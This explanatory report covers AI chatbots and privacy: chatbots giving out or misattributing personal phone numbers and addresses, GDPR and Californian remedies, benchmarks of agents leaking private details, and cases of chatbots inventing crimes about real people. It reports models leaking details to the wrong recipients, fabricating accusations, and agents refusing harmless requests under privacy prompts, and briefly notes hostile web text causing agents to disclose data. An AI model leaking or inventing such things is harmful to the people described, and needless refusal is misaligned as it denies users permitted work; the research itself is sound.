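Grok had disclosed personal data a few months earlier. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, cites a December 2025 test in which the technology site Futurism gave Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok returned correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them and current work addresses for four more. It cited a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data, as the source of some of the home addresses. These attributions are the clearest evidence of live search in any of these cases. Grok's developer, xAI, may have tightened the rules before Grok refused Novak's request, but Novak asked for a phone number and Futurism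 asked for addresses.

Sherman also asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", and all four refused. This was an easy test, because he had not named anybody. When he then asked where else he could find an address, Gemini listed people-search sites by name. ChatGPT described such services without naming any, then named ten when he asked for names.

In a larger study, *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) audited what eight models associate with ordinary people's names and built a tool that lets people check their own. PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think* (2026) reports that 458 EU residents took part and that the models generated accurate personal information about everyday users. Some of that accuracy may come from inference, since a name often hints at a person's sex and nationality, though not at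 their phone number.

### Whether public numbers can still do harm

Novak points out that every American city once distributed a book listing nearly everybody's phone number and address, and that people considered this normal. He treats privacy as a social construct. People who in the 1990s would have hated to show strangers their holiday photos now post them on Instagram but guard their phone numbers.

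The comparison is fair for part of what ChatGPT told him, since a phone book would also have linked his name to his number and address. But its reader had to know which city he lived in and could not easily look up a name from a number. When Novak entered a number that he gives out freely, Gemini correctly identified him as the owner, which none of the other four chatbots would do.

Sherman makes a similar point about public records. To get a home address from paper records, somebody has to know roughly where the person lives, visit a government building and perhaps wait. A data broker's customer needs only a name, perhaps an approximate age, and a few dollars at most. Abusers have used these services to stalk, assault and murder people. Sherman accepts that a violent person could find the same sites through a search engine, so a chatbot mainly reduces the effort, which matters most for people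 whose safety depends on being hard to find.

In the 2014 *Google Spain* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove a page from the results for a person's name even if the page is lawful. The judges reasoned that a search on a name produces a structured profile of the person that would otherwise be very hard to put together. A chatbot goes further by writing out the profile instead of listing links.

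The phone-book argument is weak in cases of misattribution, because no phone book listed a private individual as a pharmacy, a restaurant and a car wash. Misattribution also harms the callers. One woman thought she was writing to a clinic because a chatbot had given her the wrong number, and she sent Fernando her name, her photograph and a message about treatment for menopause symptoms.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many people this affects. DeleteMe, which sells removal of personal data from the web, reported a 400% rise in queries. The company profits from public concern, and without a starting figure, the rise could be from ten queries to 50. Queries also reflect worry, which press coverage can increase even if what chatbots disclose hasn't changed.

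### What the companies offer

Google told The Independent, which published Cuthbertson's article, that it had safeguards to keep personal content out of its AI search features and offered tools for requesting removal. It said it reviewed every request and acted when it could verify that the content had appeared and broke its policies. Victims may find it hard to show that the content appeared, because they hear from the callers but do not see the replies the callers got. Fernando has a screenshot only because an angry customer sent him one. The Reddit user said they had filed a legal removal request and received no answer.

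Google (2024) acknowledged that people may have a right under the GDPR to object to the processing of their data for the Gemini apps or to have inaccurate data in the apps' replies corrected. Google (2026) still includes a section on how to make such requests, and one on content removal. People can use OpenAI's privacy portal to ask the company to keep their personal data out of ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI weighs those requests against the public's interest in the information.

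Taking down a web page may not stop chatbots from repeating what was on it. Seiden and colleagues took ten of their sites offline and used the standard robots.txt file to tell all scrapers to keep away from the other ten. Neither step did much to stop chatbots from returning content that a search engine or the chatbot company had already indexed. The researchers checked only one and two weeks after the change, so the indexed copies may expire later.

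The Reddit user asked Google to block the number in all its AI output. To do that, Google would have to keep the number on a list and recognise it even when it is written with different spacing or a country code, which is much easier than removing it from the model's weights.

### Erasure and objection under the GDPR

ClearNym, another data-removal company, told Cuthbertson that victims cannot order an AI to forget and that there is "no regulatory oversight". The law gives victims more protection than that, at least in Europe. The GDPR has no general exemption for public data, so a mobile number remains personal data after its owner posts it online, although posting it may make it easier for a company to justify using it.

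Companies that scrape the web usually rely on their "legitimate interests" as the legal basis. Article 21 lets a person object to this processing for reasons related to their particular situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. A stream of calls meant for a pharmacy seems a strong reason to object, and it is hard to think of a compelling reason to keep giving out the wrong number. If the objection succeeds, Article 17 also entitles the person to have the data erased, with exceptions that include freedom of expression and information. The company normally has one month to respond and can take two more for complex requests.

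Erasure suits some of these cases better than others. A company can delete a stored copy of Novak's PDF, but if a model makes up Fernando's number each time, there may be no record to delete, and an objection or a complaint about accuracy would fit better. Memorised numbers raise the question of whether the model's weights contain personal data. PPC Land notes that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that models trained on personal data are not automatically anonymous. The companies therefore cannot assume that these rights apply only to the training data.

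Petrini says Fernando can use the GDPR to ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number. It is not clear whether Fernando has done so.

### The Californian exemption

California's Consumer Privacy Act also lets residents ask businesses to delete personal information, and a 2024 amendment confirms that such information can exist in an AI system that can output it. But the law excludes "publicly available" information. This includes lawfully available government records and information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the resident or by widely distributed media. It also includes information that the resident shared with someone without restricting the audience, if the recipient then makes it available.

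If Novak still lived in California, his old number would probably fall under this exemption because it came from a government file. An unlisted mobile number that a model happened to generate would not be exempt, but the right to delete covers only information that the business collected from the person concerned, which excludes information scraped from a third party's website.

Since August 2026, data brokers have had to process deletion requests that Californians file through a single state website. This could cut off one source of the home addresses that Grok gave out, but the exemption for public information also applies to these requests.

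No regulator seems to have announced an investigation or penalty over any of these phone number cases by early December 2026. If Fernando complained to the Spanish data protection authority, the authority would probably have to involve its Irish counterpart, because Google and OpenAI both have their main EU offices in Dublin.

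## Assistants that repeat what they were told in confidence

The private details that an assistant finds in a user's email or earlier conversations are usually correct, unlike those recalled from training data. People connect an assistant to their inbox because they want it to use these details, so developers cannot simply train the model to withhold them. Researchers therefore test whether a model shares each detail only with people who should have it.

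### Contextual integrity

Most of these tests rest on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On this view, a disclosure is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting where someone first shared the information. In an example from *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of leaks in conversations between AI agents, a patient's medical data may properly go to a physician, but sending it to a bank's loan officer would violate the patient's expectations.

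*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a disclosure by five parameters: the person the data is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of data and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information is passed on, such as medical confidentiality. Changing any of them can make a proper disclosure improper.

Suppose Ana has Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, and is due to have an operation. She asks her assistant to write to her employer about sick leave, to her surgeon about preparing for the operation, and to her health insurer to claim the cost. The assistant has all her correspondence in its context, but each letter needs different facts:

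| What the assistant knows | Employer | Surgeon | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of her absence from work | Yes | No | No |
| Diagnosis | No | Yes | Yes |
| Antidepressants she takes | No | Yes | No |
| Policy number and hospital bill | No | No | Yes |

Ana's employer needs only the dates to plan for her absence, and perhaps a medical certificate. The surgeon should know about her antidepressants because some medicines interact with anaesthetics. The insurer needs the diagnosis and the bill to assess her claim for bowel surgery, but that claim gives it no reason to learn about her depression. What the assistant should share also depends on the purpose. If Ana asked her employer for a desk near a toilet, she would have to give some medical reason, and she might choose to name the disease. The assistant should leave that choice to her.

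A filter that only recognises PII cannot make these distinctions, even if it finds every identifier, because it does not account for who will read the text. "Ana will be away for four weeks" and "Ana is having part of her bowel removed" contain the same identifier, her name. If the filter masks the name, the employer cannot tell who will be away, and if it leaves the name in, both sentences get through. The filter would probably also mask the policy number, which the insurer needs. Masking medical terms as well would keep the operation out of the letter to the employer, but it would also remove details the surgeon needs from the letter to the surgeon.

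### From questions to actions

Early tests were simple. A typical case in ConfAIde (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) had one secret to protect and one piece of information to reveal. GPT-4 disclosed private information improperly 39% of the time, according to *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025). PrivacyLens, also from 2024, tested something closer to the work of an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Its 493 scenarios included simulated records of what an agent had already read, and the model then had to take the final action, such as sending an email.

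*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on whole tasks in working copies of a discussion forum, a shop and the software project site GitLab. Each of the 246 tasks came with a chat, email thread or note that contained both the information the agent needed and private facts it did not need. In one task, the agent had to comment on a colleague's code after reading a chat about it. It approved the code as instructed, but its comment also mentioned another person's upcoming absence.

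The researchers then added a prompt that explained which kinds of data were sensitive and gave worked examples of leaving them out:

| Agent's model | Leaks before | Leaks after | Task success before | Task success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

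Task success fell mainly because the agents refused harmless requests, such as commenting on a post. The agents leaked most when writing long texts. At least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. All of these agents failed more than half their tasks, and an agent that gives up early has less opportunity to leak, so the low leak rates may partly reflect low ability.

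Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models directly whether it was acceptable to share the private facts, and concluded that such questions make models look safer than they are. This holds for GPT-4o, which scored 91.5% on the questions but kept the facts private in only 63.8% of tasks. But the paper's comparison appears to use task-success rates in place of the privacy scores from the tasks. With the privacy scores from its main results, GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on both tests, and the two Llama models did better in the tasks than on the questions. The questions are therefore a poor guide to behaviour, and can make a model look either more or less safe than it is.

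### What ChatGPT stores

Most of the evidence about assistants comes from fictitious users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 real people, who had obtained them under the GDPR's right of access and donated them. The histories of 65 participants contained a total of 2,050 stored memories, which are short notes that ChatGPT keeps for use in later conversations.

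Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message with a request such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT created the other 96% unasked, although the researchers searched for particular words and may have missed requests phrased differently. About 28% of the entries contained personal data as defined by the GDPR, and 7% contained special-category data, which includes health, religion and political opinions. ChatGPT had saved health information about roughly 35% of participants. OpenAI permits ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked, but its documentation indicates that the company trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless the user requests it.

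These percentages are approximate. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and in a sample of 100 entries it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on average. The annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. The 28% also looks low under the GDPR, which defines personal data so broadly that even the entry "User likes Nirvana" probably qualifies when it is stored in a named person's account. The figure is closer to the share of entries that look personal on their own.

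The legal categories also miss much of what people would want to keep private. Dash and colleagues found that 52% of entries contained information about a person's state of mind, mostly wishes and goals. One entry recorded that a user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions. A search for account numbers would not flag that entry, but few people would want it in a job application.

### Memories in the wrong message

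Mireshghallah and colleagues tested whether models keep stored personal details out of messages where they do not belong. They generated profiles of ten fictitious people, each with about 147 details covering subjects such as health, money, housing and relationships. Models then wrote messages for about 46 tasks per person, including negotiating a lease and applying for a loan.

People disagree about what is private, so the researchers had GPT-5 label each detail from the standpoint of three kinds of person: one who guards privacy strictly, one who weighs it against convenience and one who is unconcerned. They scored only the details on which all three standpoints agreed. An average task had about seven details to include and 84 to leave out. The researchers ran every task five times on each model, with these results for six of the eight:

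| Model | Private details revealed at least once | Needed details included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The middle column measures the worst case, counting a detail as revealed if it appears even once in any message that should have omitted it. If a model has probability p of revealing a detail in each message, the chance that it does so at least once in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The average detail was out of place in about 26 of a person's tasks, or 130 messages over five runs. Over that many messages, a p of only 0.2% gives about a 23% chance of at least one disclosure. GPT-5's 25.1% therefore suggests that somebody who uses an assistant for years will probably have some details revealed where they should have been omitted,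 but it does not mean that a quarter of its messages leaked.

Some of the disclosures had no apparent relevance to the message. A message to an emergency room about current symptoms mentioned a withheld bonus of $3,500, and one to a human resources department gave the case number of the user's divorce. A letter to a landlord said that the user's nursing licence had been suspended. More often, a model kept to the right subject but gave too much detail. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the financial details the office needed, but also 14.3% of those it should have left out.

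*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the published data because many labels are missing and some memories make sense only alongside others. Many of the missing labels are probably deliberate. Of the 147 details, 7 are labelled for inclusion and 84 for omission. The rest, more than a third, are unlabelled because the three standpoints disagreed or GPT-5 was unsure. A more serious weakness may be that GPT-5 supplied the labels and was also one of the models tested, which could favour it over the others.

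Adding more private details to GPT-5's memory made it reveal more of them, but it did not include a larger share of the details needed for the task. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can also make it reveal stored details where they are irrelevant, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Agents in the office

An agent with access to email, chat and calendars gathers its own context, so it may come across private facts that the user didn't have in mind. Fu and colleagues built 125 office tasks in which an agent writes a message. Most tasks contain four facts that the message needs and four that it should leave out. In their example, a data scientist asks for a larger computing budget, and the agent tells the head of department that staff play games while the system is down.

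Across nine models, the share of tasks in which the model disclosed at least one private fact ranged from 15.8% (DeepSeek-R1) to 50.9% (Grok-3). However, DeepSeek-R1 conveyed only 53% of the facts it needed to convey. Messages to superiors leaked private facts more often than messages to subordinates. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 conveyed more of the needed facts but also leaked more. When users listed places for GPT-5 to look, as a busy person might, the share of tasks with a leak nearly doubled, and the messages contained fewer of the needed facts.

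Later tests found much higher leak rates. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) ran 15 agents through 117 scenarios. The agents leaked information in an average of 67.9% of the scenarios. In one, a user wants to send a colleague a list of office supplies, and the agent includes personal items from the same shopping list that would have been fine to send to the user's family.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) tested more recent models on 936 tasks across 11 applications. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, and in 43.6% when it ran in another program, OpenClaw. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% or 45.0%, depending on the software, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 94.4%. All of them completed at least 95% of the tasks, so failure at the tasks does not explain the leaks. When Claude Opus 5 attempted every task five times, the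 share of tasks in which it leaked at least once rose from 32.5% to 46.0%.

Neither study estimates everyday risk, because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios in which a trial agent completed the task and leaked, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. The differences between models are more informative. Among the agents in *Capable but Careless* that were good at including the required information, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%. A capable agent can therefore avoid leaking in most scenarios, although many do not.

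Leak rates also varied widely by type of data. Agents in the *AgentCIScope* tests leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. The data they leaked least is the kind a PII filter would also catch, so adding such a filter would help least with bookings and preferences.

### The price of caution

Telling a model to be careful is easy but often makes it less useful. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced its violations in the office tasks from 27.8% to 21.3%, but the share of needed facts it conveyed also fell, from 93.0% to 81.0%. When Fu and colleagues instead told it to consider whether each item suited the particular sender and recipient, violations fell to 22.1% and the share of needed facts fell only to 84.9%. Mireshghallah and colleagues found the same trade-off with stored memories,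 where stricter prompts made GPT-5 disclose less of everything, including what the recipient needed.

A separate check on each outgoing message seems to work better. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *AgentPrivArena*, converted 389 of the PrivacyLens scenarios into tasks on working email, chat and calendar software. As each agent read documents, a second model, GPT-5.4, listed the facts in them together with the sender, the intended recipient and the conditions for sharing. Before a message went out, GPT-5.4 could approve each fact, replace it with something vaguer or block it. The researchers compared three rules for that decision, averaged over five agents:

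| Safeguard | Tasks with a leak | Helpfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 2.60 |
| General privacy instruction | 43.0% | 2.64 |
| Check: is it PII about someone else? | 26.5% | 2.55 |
| Check: does the task need it? | 19.7% | 2.59 |
| Check: is it appropriate for this recipient and purpose? | 17.8% | 2.59 |

The PII rule did worst of the three, even though GPT-5.4 can interpret a sentence far better than a simple pattern filter. The rule did not cover facts about the users themselves, which may explain part of the gap. The other two rules performed almost equally well, so much of the benefit of contextual integrity may come from asking whether the task requires the fact.

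GPT-5.4's list omitted about 30% of the protected facts that the agents read, so the check could not stop those from leaking. Too much caution was sometimes a problem too, and in one task the agent sent a message that answered nothing. Three language models decided by majority vote whether a leak had occurred, and no human had yet checked their decisions.

Goel and Gurevych report an even better outcome. Three light interventions each reduced leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points in runs where the agent attempted the task, and the agents also included more of the required information. Caution therefore does not always make agents less useful, but some of the disagreement between studies may come from how they measured usefulness. Fu and colleagues counted every needed fact, so a single missing date lowered the score. A message without that date could still get a high rating on Wang and Zhang's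 three-point scale.

### Documents the asker may not see

Ana is entitled to read everything in her own inbox, but a company's assistant may retrieve documents that the person asking has no right to open. Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context. The software first copies the company's documents into a search index, often through an account that can open all of them. It then ranks passages by their relevance to the question, regardless of whether the asker is allowed to read them. If a warehouse worker asks whether any jobs are at risk, the most relevant passage may be a draft redundancy list from the personnel department.

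The software therefore has to enforce access rights before retrieval. It can store the list of permitted readers with each document's passages and search only the passages that the user may open. It also has to update these lists promptly, or an employee who has left the personnel department will still get its files. Telling the model to keep the redundancy list secret is a weak substitute, since the model can still copy it into a reply. A check on the finished reply may miss a paraphrase. A refusal can also reveal the secret, for example if the assistant replies that it cannot discuss the redundancies planned for March.

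Stored memories need the same protection when several people share an assistant, and *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes checking the audience's rights before a memory reaches the model. *GapLeak* (2026) gives evidence that instructions alone are not enough. Telling web agents to use as little data as possible made them complete fewer tasks and only partly reduced disclosure, because they could still reach the more sensitive sources. Hostile text in a web page or document can also cause an agent to disclose what it has gathered.

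However, access rights would not keep Ana's diagnosis out of the letter to her employer. She is allowed to read her own medical file, so her assistant is too. Only a check on who will receive the letter would prevent the disclosure.

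## False accusations of crime and wrongdoing

A chatbot can also combine true details about somebody with a crime that never happened. Two well-documented cases, one concerning a Norwegian father and the other an American solar company, led to legal proceedings. As of early December 2026, neither seems to have produced a ruling on whether the chatbot's developer broke the law.

### The murder story

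Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two sons, aged 7 and 10, and had tried to murder a third. It said the boys had died in a pond near the family's home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that Holmen had been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this happened, but Holmen is from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the boys in the story was close to that between two of his own.

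The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that it is unclear how ChatGPT produced the true details. It may have memorised a text about the family or used a stored memory of an earlier chat. Chance could also explain much of the match. The name suggests Norway, where Trondheim is one of the largest cities. The reply first described Holmen as the father of two boys and mentioned a third son only later, so the model may have had no information about how many children he has. Many people ask chatbots about themselves, and those who get a striking match are the most likely to complain.

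The invented murder is easier to explain, because news stories that introduce a private person by full name are often about crimes. A model that has to write about an unknown man will therefore probably produce a crime report sometimes.

Holmen wrote to OpenAI and got a template answer. On 20 March 2025 noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, complained on his behalf to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the story and fine-tune the model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine. ChatGPT could by then search the web and, as noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges, no longer called him a murderer.

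### Accuracy and rectification

The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody complains. Whether data is inaccurate depends partly on the controller's purpose in using it. Article 16 adds a right to rectification, which lets a person require the controller to correct inaccurate data about them and complete data that is misleadingly incomplete.

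noyb had already tried to get a correction from OpenAI in a case about a public figure's date of birth. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports that the group took its complaint about ChatGPT's inventions to the Austrian regulator in April 2024. According to noyb, OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date and could only block it in replies to certain prompts.

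Rectification works well for a database, where a clerk can correct the date in a field, but a language model has no such field to edit. In Holmen's case there is also no true conviction to replace the false one. ChatGPT usually has no reliable information about a private person, and the accurate answer is to say so. Training the model to abstain might therefore satisfy the law better than teaching it more about Holmen's family.

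Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) suggests that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. A short story in which Holmen fights a dragon would probably not count. The murder story much more clearly does, because ChatGPT presented it as fact in answer to a factual question. The GDPR still applies even though the story is false, since the right to correct inaccurate data would be pointless if only true statements were personal data.

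### Whether a disclaimer is enough

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. noyb treats such warnings as an admission that the model cannot comply with the accuracy principle. This inference goes too far, because the law requires reasonable steps, and a company can take all of them and still make errors.

However, a warning does not correct the false statement. It also appears with both true and false replies, so it does not help readers tell them apart. If 95% of a chatbot's statements about people were correct, a reader who took the warning seriously would still have good reason to believe any particular one. Holmen worried that people would think there is "no smoke without fire". People who repeat an accusation are also likely to leave out the warning.

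OpenAI's best argument probably rests on the purpose of the data, since an invented murder would matter much less if people used ChatGPT only to write fiction. But they also use it to look up facts, and OpenAI has added a search tool that helps them do so. OpenAI could also have taken other steps, since its later models abstain far more often when unsure. A regulator could reasonably find a disclaimer useful alongside such steps but inadequate by itself.

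### Blocking a name

A developer can also use software to block replies that contain a particular person's name or a particular claim about them. noyb accepts that this may limit the damage, but objects that the false information stays in the system and that the GDPR covers internal data as well as published data.

This objection is convincing when a model has memorised a false statement, because a differently worded prompt may still extract it. It is less clear what remains in the weights if the model invented the statement. The story about Holmen may not have existed anywhere until ChatGPT wrote it, and a second attempt might have produced a different crime. In that case the weights contain a tendency to write something false about him, and it is uncertain whether a regulator would call that tendency inaccurate personal data. Holmen cannot easily find out what OpenAI holds because, according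 to noyb, the company does not comply properly with the right of access either.

noyb also points out that OpenAI uses conversations for training by default, so a later model might learn the story from Holmen's own chat. One conversation would seldom be enough, judging by how rarely models in the Enron experiments reproduced details that occurred once. Press coverage is a more likely source. Many articles now put Holmen's name beside the word "murder", although they also explain that the accusation is false.

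Blocking has practical limits too. A filter for Holmen's full name could miss a misspelling or a question about "the Trondheim father in the ChatGPT case". A filter for a common name would also block replies about other people who share it. Mark Walters is the name of both an American radio host, about whom ChatGPT invented an embezzlement case, and a former England footballer, so blocking it would prevent accurate replies about either man. Blocking is most useful for quickly stopping a known falsehood while the developer looks for a better remedy.

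### Ireland and the Italian fine

Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU office leads cross-border cases. noyb tried to keep Holmen's case in Norway by arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office mainly handled sales and that the company made its decisions about the model in the United States. But by 30 June 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission was leading the case. noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026.

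Jurisdiction also decided the outcome of an earlier penalty, the €15 million fine on OpenAI that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced in December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without identifying a legal basis and had breached its duty to be open with users. The fine was therefore mainly about training and transparency, not invented accusations.

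The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged breaches, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). The annulment therefore does not show that OpenAI's training was lawful, and it has little bearing on Holmen's prospects. It leaves Europe with few precedents, since Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts the Italian fine as the only one for generative AI.

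### Wolf River Electric

Web search seems to have ended the story about Holmen, but it did not prevent a false accusation against Wolf River Electric, which installs solar panels in Minnesota. In September 2024 the company's employees found the accusation in an AI Overview, the summary that a Google model writes above ordinary search results. The overview, according to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), filed with its complaint, stated that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices, but the attorney general had never sued it.

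The overview cited four sources. A press release from the attorney general and a local news report described a real 2022 lawsuit against other solar businesses, and neither mentioned Wolf River. The other two were a customer review and a newspaper article about homeowners who had paid hidden fees. Wolf River says none of the four reported a lawsuit against it, but does not deny that the newspaper article mentioned the company. The model may have combined the company's name from one page with the lawsuit from another.

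Other searches produced different versions. One dated the lawsuit to April 2022, and another to March 2024, when the attorney general did sue four solar lenders. A third implied that Wolf River was among the companies whose settlements had returned over $300,000 to consumers. The searches contained words such as "lawsuit" or "sued", which may have led the model to describe a court case. But Google's autocomplete suggested many of these searches, so a customer who had typed only the company's name could reach the accusation with one click.

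Wolf River says a Reddit user repeated the accusation as fact, and several customers filed complaints with the attorney general after an overview suggested doing so. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive explained that the claim was false. A non-profit withdrew from projects worth about $174,000. Including two smaller losses, Wolf River's complaint lists about $390,000 in lost business, all in March 2025.

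The company claims much more than that. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes a letter putting its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and a later estimate of $110 million to $210 million. To support those figures, Wolf River will need evidence that the overview caused many more customers to leave.

Google tried to move the case from state to federal court, but federal judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back on 9 January 2026. The $24.7 million letter, which Google received in March 2025, had started a 30-day deadline, but Google did not act until June. The judge did not consider whether the overview was defamatory, and no court appears to have decided that since.

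### What a defamation claim requires

In the United States, a defamation plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact to a third party, was at fault, and caused harm. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A private person or company usually has to prove only negligence. Courts may presume harm when the statement accuses someone of a crime or of misconduct in their trade.

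Holmen might have struggled under these rules, because he asked the question himself and noyb does not report that ChatGPT gave the story to anyone else. The GDPR's accuracy principle does not require that anyone else received it.

Section 230, a US federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them. Wolf River argues that this protection does not apply because Google's software wrote the statements rather than displaying someone else's. The argument looks strong, since none of the linked pages contained the accusation.

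### Walters v. OpenAI

In the best-known American decision on a chatbot's false accusation, the court ruled for the developer. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a real lawsuit. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, of fraud and embezzlement. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters describes the supposed case, Gottlieb v. Walters, as nonexistent.

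On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Gibson Dunn, OpenAI's law firm, reports that she accepted all its arguments. She found that the reply had no defamatory meaning, that Walters had not proved even negligence, and that he could not recover damages.

To decide what the reply meant, the judge asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood it, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the ruling as saying that Riehl had received repeated warnings from ChatGPT that it "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information". He also admitted that he had not believed the accusation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI,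 L.L.C* (2025).

The decision therefore does not establish that a disclaimer alone protects a developer. Walters would have lost on fault or damages even if Riehl had received no warning. A Georgia trial court's ruling also does not bind a court in Minnesota, where the alleged facts are very different:

| | Walters v. OpenAI | Wolf River v. Google, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | One journalist, who did not believe the claim | Customers, some of whom cancelled contracts |
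| Warning | Repeated warnings about false information | A general notice, visible only after clicking "Show more" |
| Apparent source | ChatGPT's summary of a complaint | "Recent news reports", with links |
| Claimant | A nationally known radio host | A local company that appears not to be a public figure |
| Harm | No recoverable damages | Specific lost contracts |

The notice in the AI Overview read "Generative AI is experimental. For legal advice, consult a professional." A homeowner choosing an installer is not looking for legal advice, and might reasonably assume that Google's links supported the claim. Google could argue that careful readers would have opened the links and seen that the sources did not name Wolf River as a defendant, but this defence is weaker because Google presented the overview as a substitute for reading the sources.

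### After a company has been told

A developer cannot foresee every false statement its model will make, but it has less excuse for repeating one that somebody has reported. Riehl received the claim about Walters in his own conversation, whereas an AI Overview can reappear for anybody who searches. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that Wolf River tried and failed to correct the overview with Google's own tools before it sued. If Google received those requests and kept showing the accusation, negligence would be easier to prove. That could also support a finding of actual malice, though Wolf River would have to show that the relevant people at Google knew the statement was false.

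James Keene, a former FBI operative whose time in prison inspired the television series *Black Bird*, makes a similar argument. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that an AI Overview described him as sentenced to life for murdering three women, and that false claims continued into September 2026, long after he complained. A federal judge allowed part of his case to proceed that month. In July, Google also failed to get a case by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Neither ruling decided that Google had defamed anyone.

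A German court held Google liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling*, reports that Google planned to appeal. The publishers had sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not correct the overviews, according to ASIS International (2026). The case suggests that search companies may get less protection for summaries their models write than for links to other people's pages.

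### Why redaction does not help

Masking names would not have stopped either accusation. If a redaction filter had replaced Holmen's name with "[NAME]" in ChatGPT's reply, he would still have known the reply was about him, because he had just typed his name into the question. An employer or neighbour who asked the same thing would also have known. Masking the town and the boys' ages would not have changed that.

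The filter would do even worse on one of the overviews about Wolf River, which said that Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, had sued the company. A company name is not personal data, so a PII filter might mask Ellison's name and leave the accusation against Wolf River intact. If the filter also hid company names, it would remove accurate reports about businesses that Ellison did sue.

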